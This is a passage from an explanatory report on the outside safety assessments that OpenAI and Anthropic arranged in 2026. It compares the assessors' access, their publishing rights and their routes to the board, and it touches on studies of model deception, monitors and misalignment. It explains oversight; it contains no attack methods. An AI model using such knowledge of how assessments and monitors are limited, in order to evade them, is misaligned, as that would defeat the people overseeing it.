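Many safety researchers complained that this wasn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that during his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to negotiate at all. Both men have reason to be angry with the company, but anyone who compares the terms with the pledge can see that they differ.

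Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves the members of some research teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check its claims, but Transluce's account confirms the one about staff approval. Transluce adds that OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to screen visitors who will see its most valuable secrets, but it could misuse the screening to exclude a known critic.

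METR's scope also shrank. In October it proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed study is "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. thezvi points out that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

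The four studies mostly deal with models, whereas OpenAI's failures in July mostly involved people and procedures. An assessor who wanted to know why the hacking tests resumed on July 7 would need the on-call staff's messages, the incident record and an account from whoever approved the restart. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could interview those people only if OpenAI approved each of them, and couldn't read their Slack messages. An internal auditor with the usual right to see records and staff could do both.

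OpenAI replied that the access was deep and covered the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. In a statement to NPR, the company said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The security argument is partly persuasive, because every outsider with a login is another way into the company. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing the risk with measures such as clean rooms (secure places where reviewers can read material but not remove it) and limits on how long and how fast reviewers can read. OpenAI already requires its assessors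 to work on site. Such measures protect secrets without limiting in advance whom an assessor may interview, so security doesn't fully explain the approved list.

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a study that one company does mainly to help another's researchers isn't an independent assessment, and directors shouldn't count it as one.

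### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement a month earlier, on October 15. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

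Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is the clearest difference from OpenAI's terms. An Anthropic engineer with a worry can raise it informally with METR, whereas OpenAI would be notified if an engineer who isn't on Apollo's approved list talked to Apollo.

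Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more willing to compromise. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Public pressure may have helped shift Anthropic's position, and other assessors could use its terms as a precedent.

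The terms depend on the evaluator, however. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

- At the first, evaluators carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they can challenge in public.
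- At the third, they have access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR is the only evaluator there so far.

Investors or directors who hear from Anthropic that several independent evaluators are examining its work should ask how many of those evaluators are allowed to publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

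Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team of six can't audit a frontier laboratory, and would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR researcher. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had faced the same problem and gave much of their reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which lets it hire more people and makes it less dependent on money from the companies it examines.

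Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently at the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR has daily access, but bank examiners work for the government, which chooses them and can punish a bank that obstructs them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR could tell the public, and Anthropic would have broken a voluntary pledge.

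If Anthropic's lawyers investigated a serious breach, the exclusion of legally privileged information might prevent METR from reading the best account of what went wrong. Outsiders most want an explanation in such cases. Anthropic could avoid the problem by keeping a factual record of each incident, including times, logs and staff messages, separate from its lawyers' advice.

METR's presence inside Anthropic hasn't stopped it from publishing at least one assessment that was uncomfortable for the company. On November 5, three weeks after the announcement, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI, and led some people to call for new regulation. It isn't clear how much the report relied on the new access, since METR had already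 been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year.

### Who can reach the directors

People use the word "auditor" for at least four jobs, which differ in what the person may see and who reads the result.

| | What they may see | Independence | Who reads the report | Guaranteed route to directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | The accounts and the controls behind them | Outside accounting firm; the audit committee hires and pays it | Investors and the audit committee | Yes, by law at a listed company |
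| Compliance auditor | Whatever shows whether the company meets a written standard, law or order | Outside firm, usually chosen and paid by the company | The company, its customers or a regulator | Only if an order or contract provides one, as with Meta's assessor |
| Technical assessor | Models, tests and training records within an agreed scope | Outside research group; the company chooses it and may approve its staff | Usually the public, after redactions | Only by contract, as with Transluce |
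| Internal auditor | In principle, any record or employee | Employee; the board approves appointment and removal | The audit committee | Yes, under the profession's standards, if the company has one |

Only the financial auditor and the internal auditor have a dependable way to reach directors, and they are the least likely to examine a frontier model. The financial auditor has the strongest legal protection, but under the narrow reading of accounting controls in the SolarWinds case, the job would not include checking how model weights are protected. The internal auditor could look at everything, but would need technical help and a board that asked for more than a review of the accounts.

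Compliance auditors already work at AI companies. Gomez and colleagues mention the security certificates that developers display to customers, which show that an outside firm has checked the developer against a general information security standard. Such standards weren't written for companies whose products break into other people's computers, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still run its most dangerous tests without a monitor.

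Technical assessors understand the models best and depend most on the company's goodwill. Transluce has a written right to go to the committee. CNA's account of METR's terms at Anthropic includes no comparable right to meet the safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Publication partly makes up for this, since directors can read the reports. But a published report leaves out redacted evidence and may take months, so a director who relies on it learns of a dangerous test no earlier, and in no more detail, than the public does.

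Boards can fix this without much difficulty. At listed companies, the audit committee already chooses the financial auditor, so that managers don't pick the people who check them. A safety committee could choose its company's technical assessors in the same way, approve any refusal of access, and receive every report unredacted. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could add a quarterly private session with METR without changing what METR may read. OpenAI's committee could ask Apollo and METR for the same sessions, and could also decide which employees they may interview, so that the managers being assessed don't make that choice.

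Schuett warns that too many separate checks can tire a board. Directors who receive one report on deception, another on monitors, a security certificate and an opinion on the accounts may assume that together these cover every major risk. He gives the example of a board that believes in its company's safety framework without knowing that staff never put parts of it into practice. Somebody, normally internal audit, has to list the company's main risks and mark which of them each report covers. A company without internal auditors can give this task to the committee's own staff. At OpenAI in November 2026, such a list would have shown that no report covered incident response, among other gaps.
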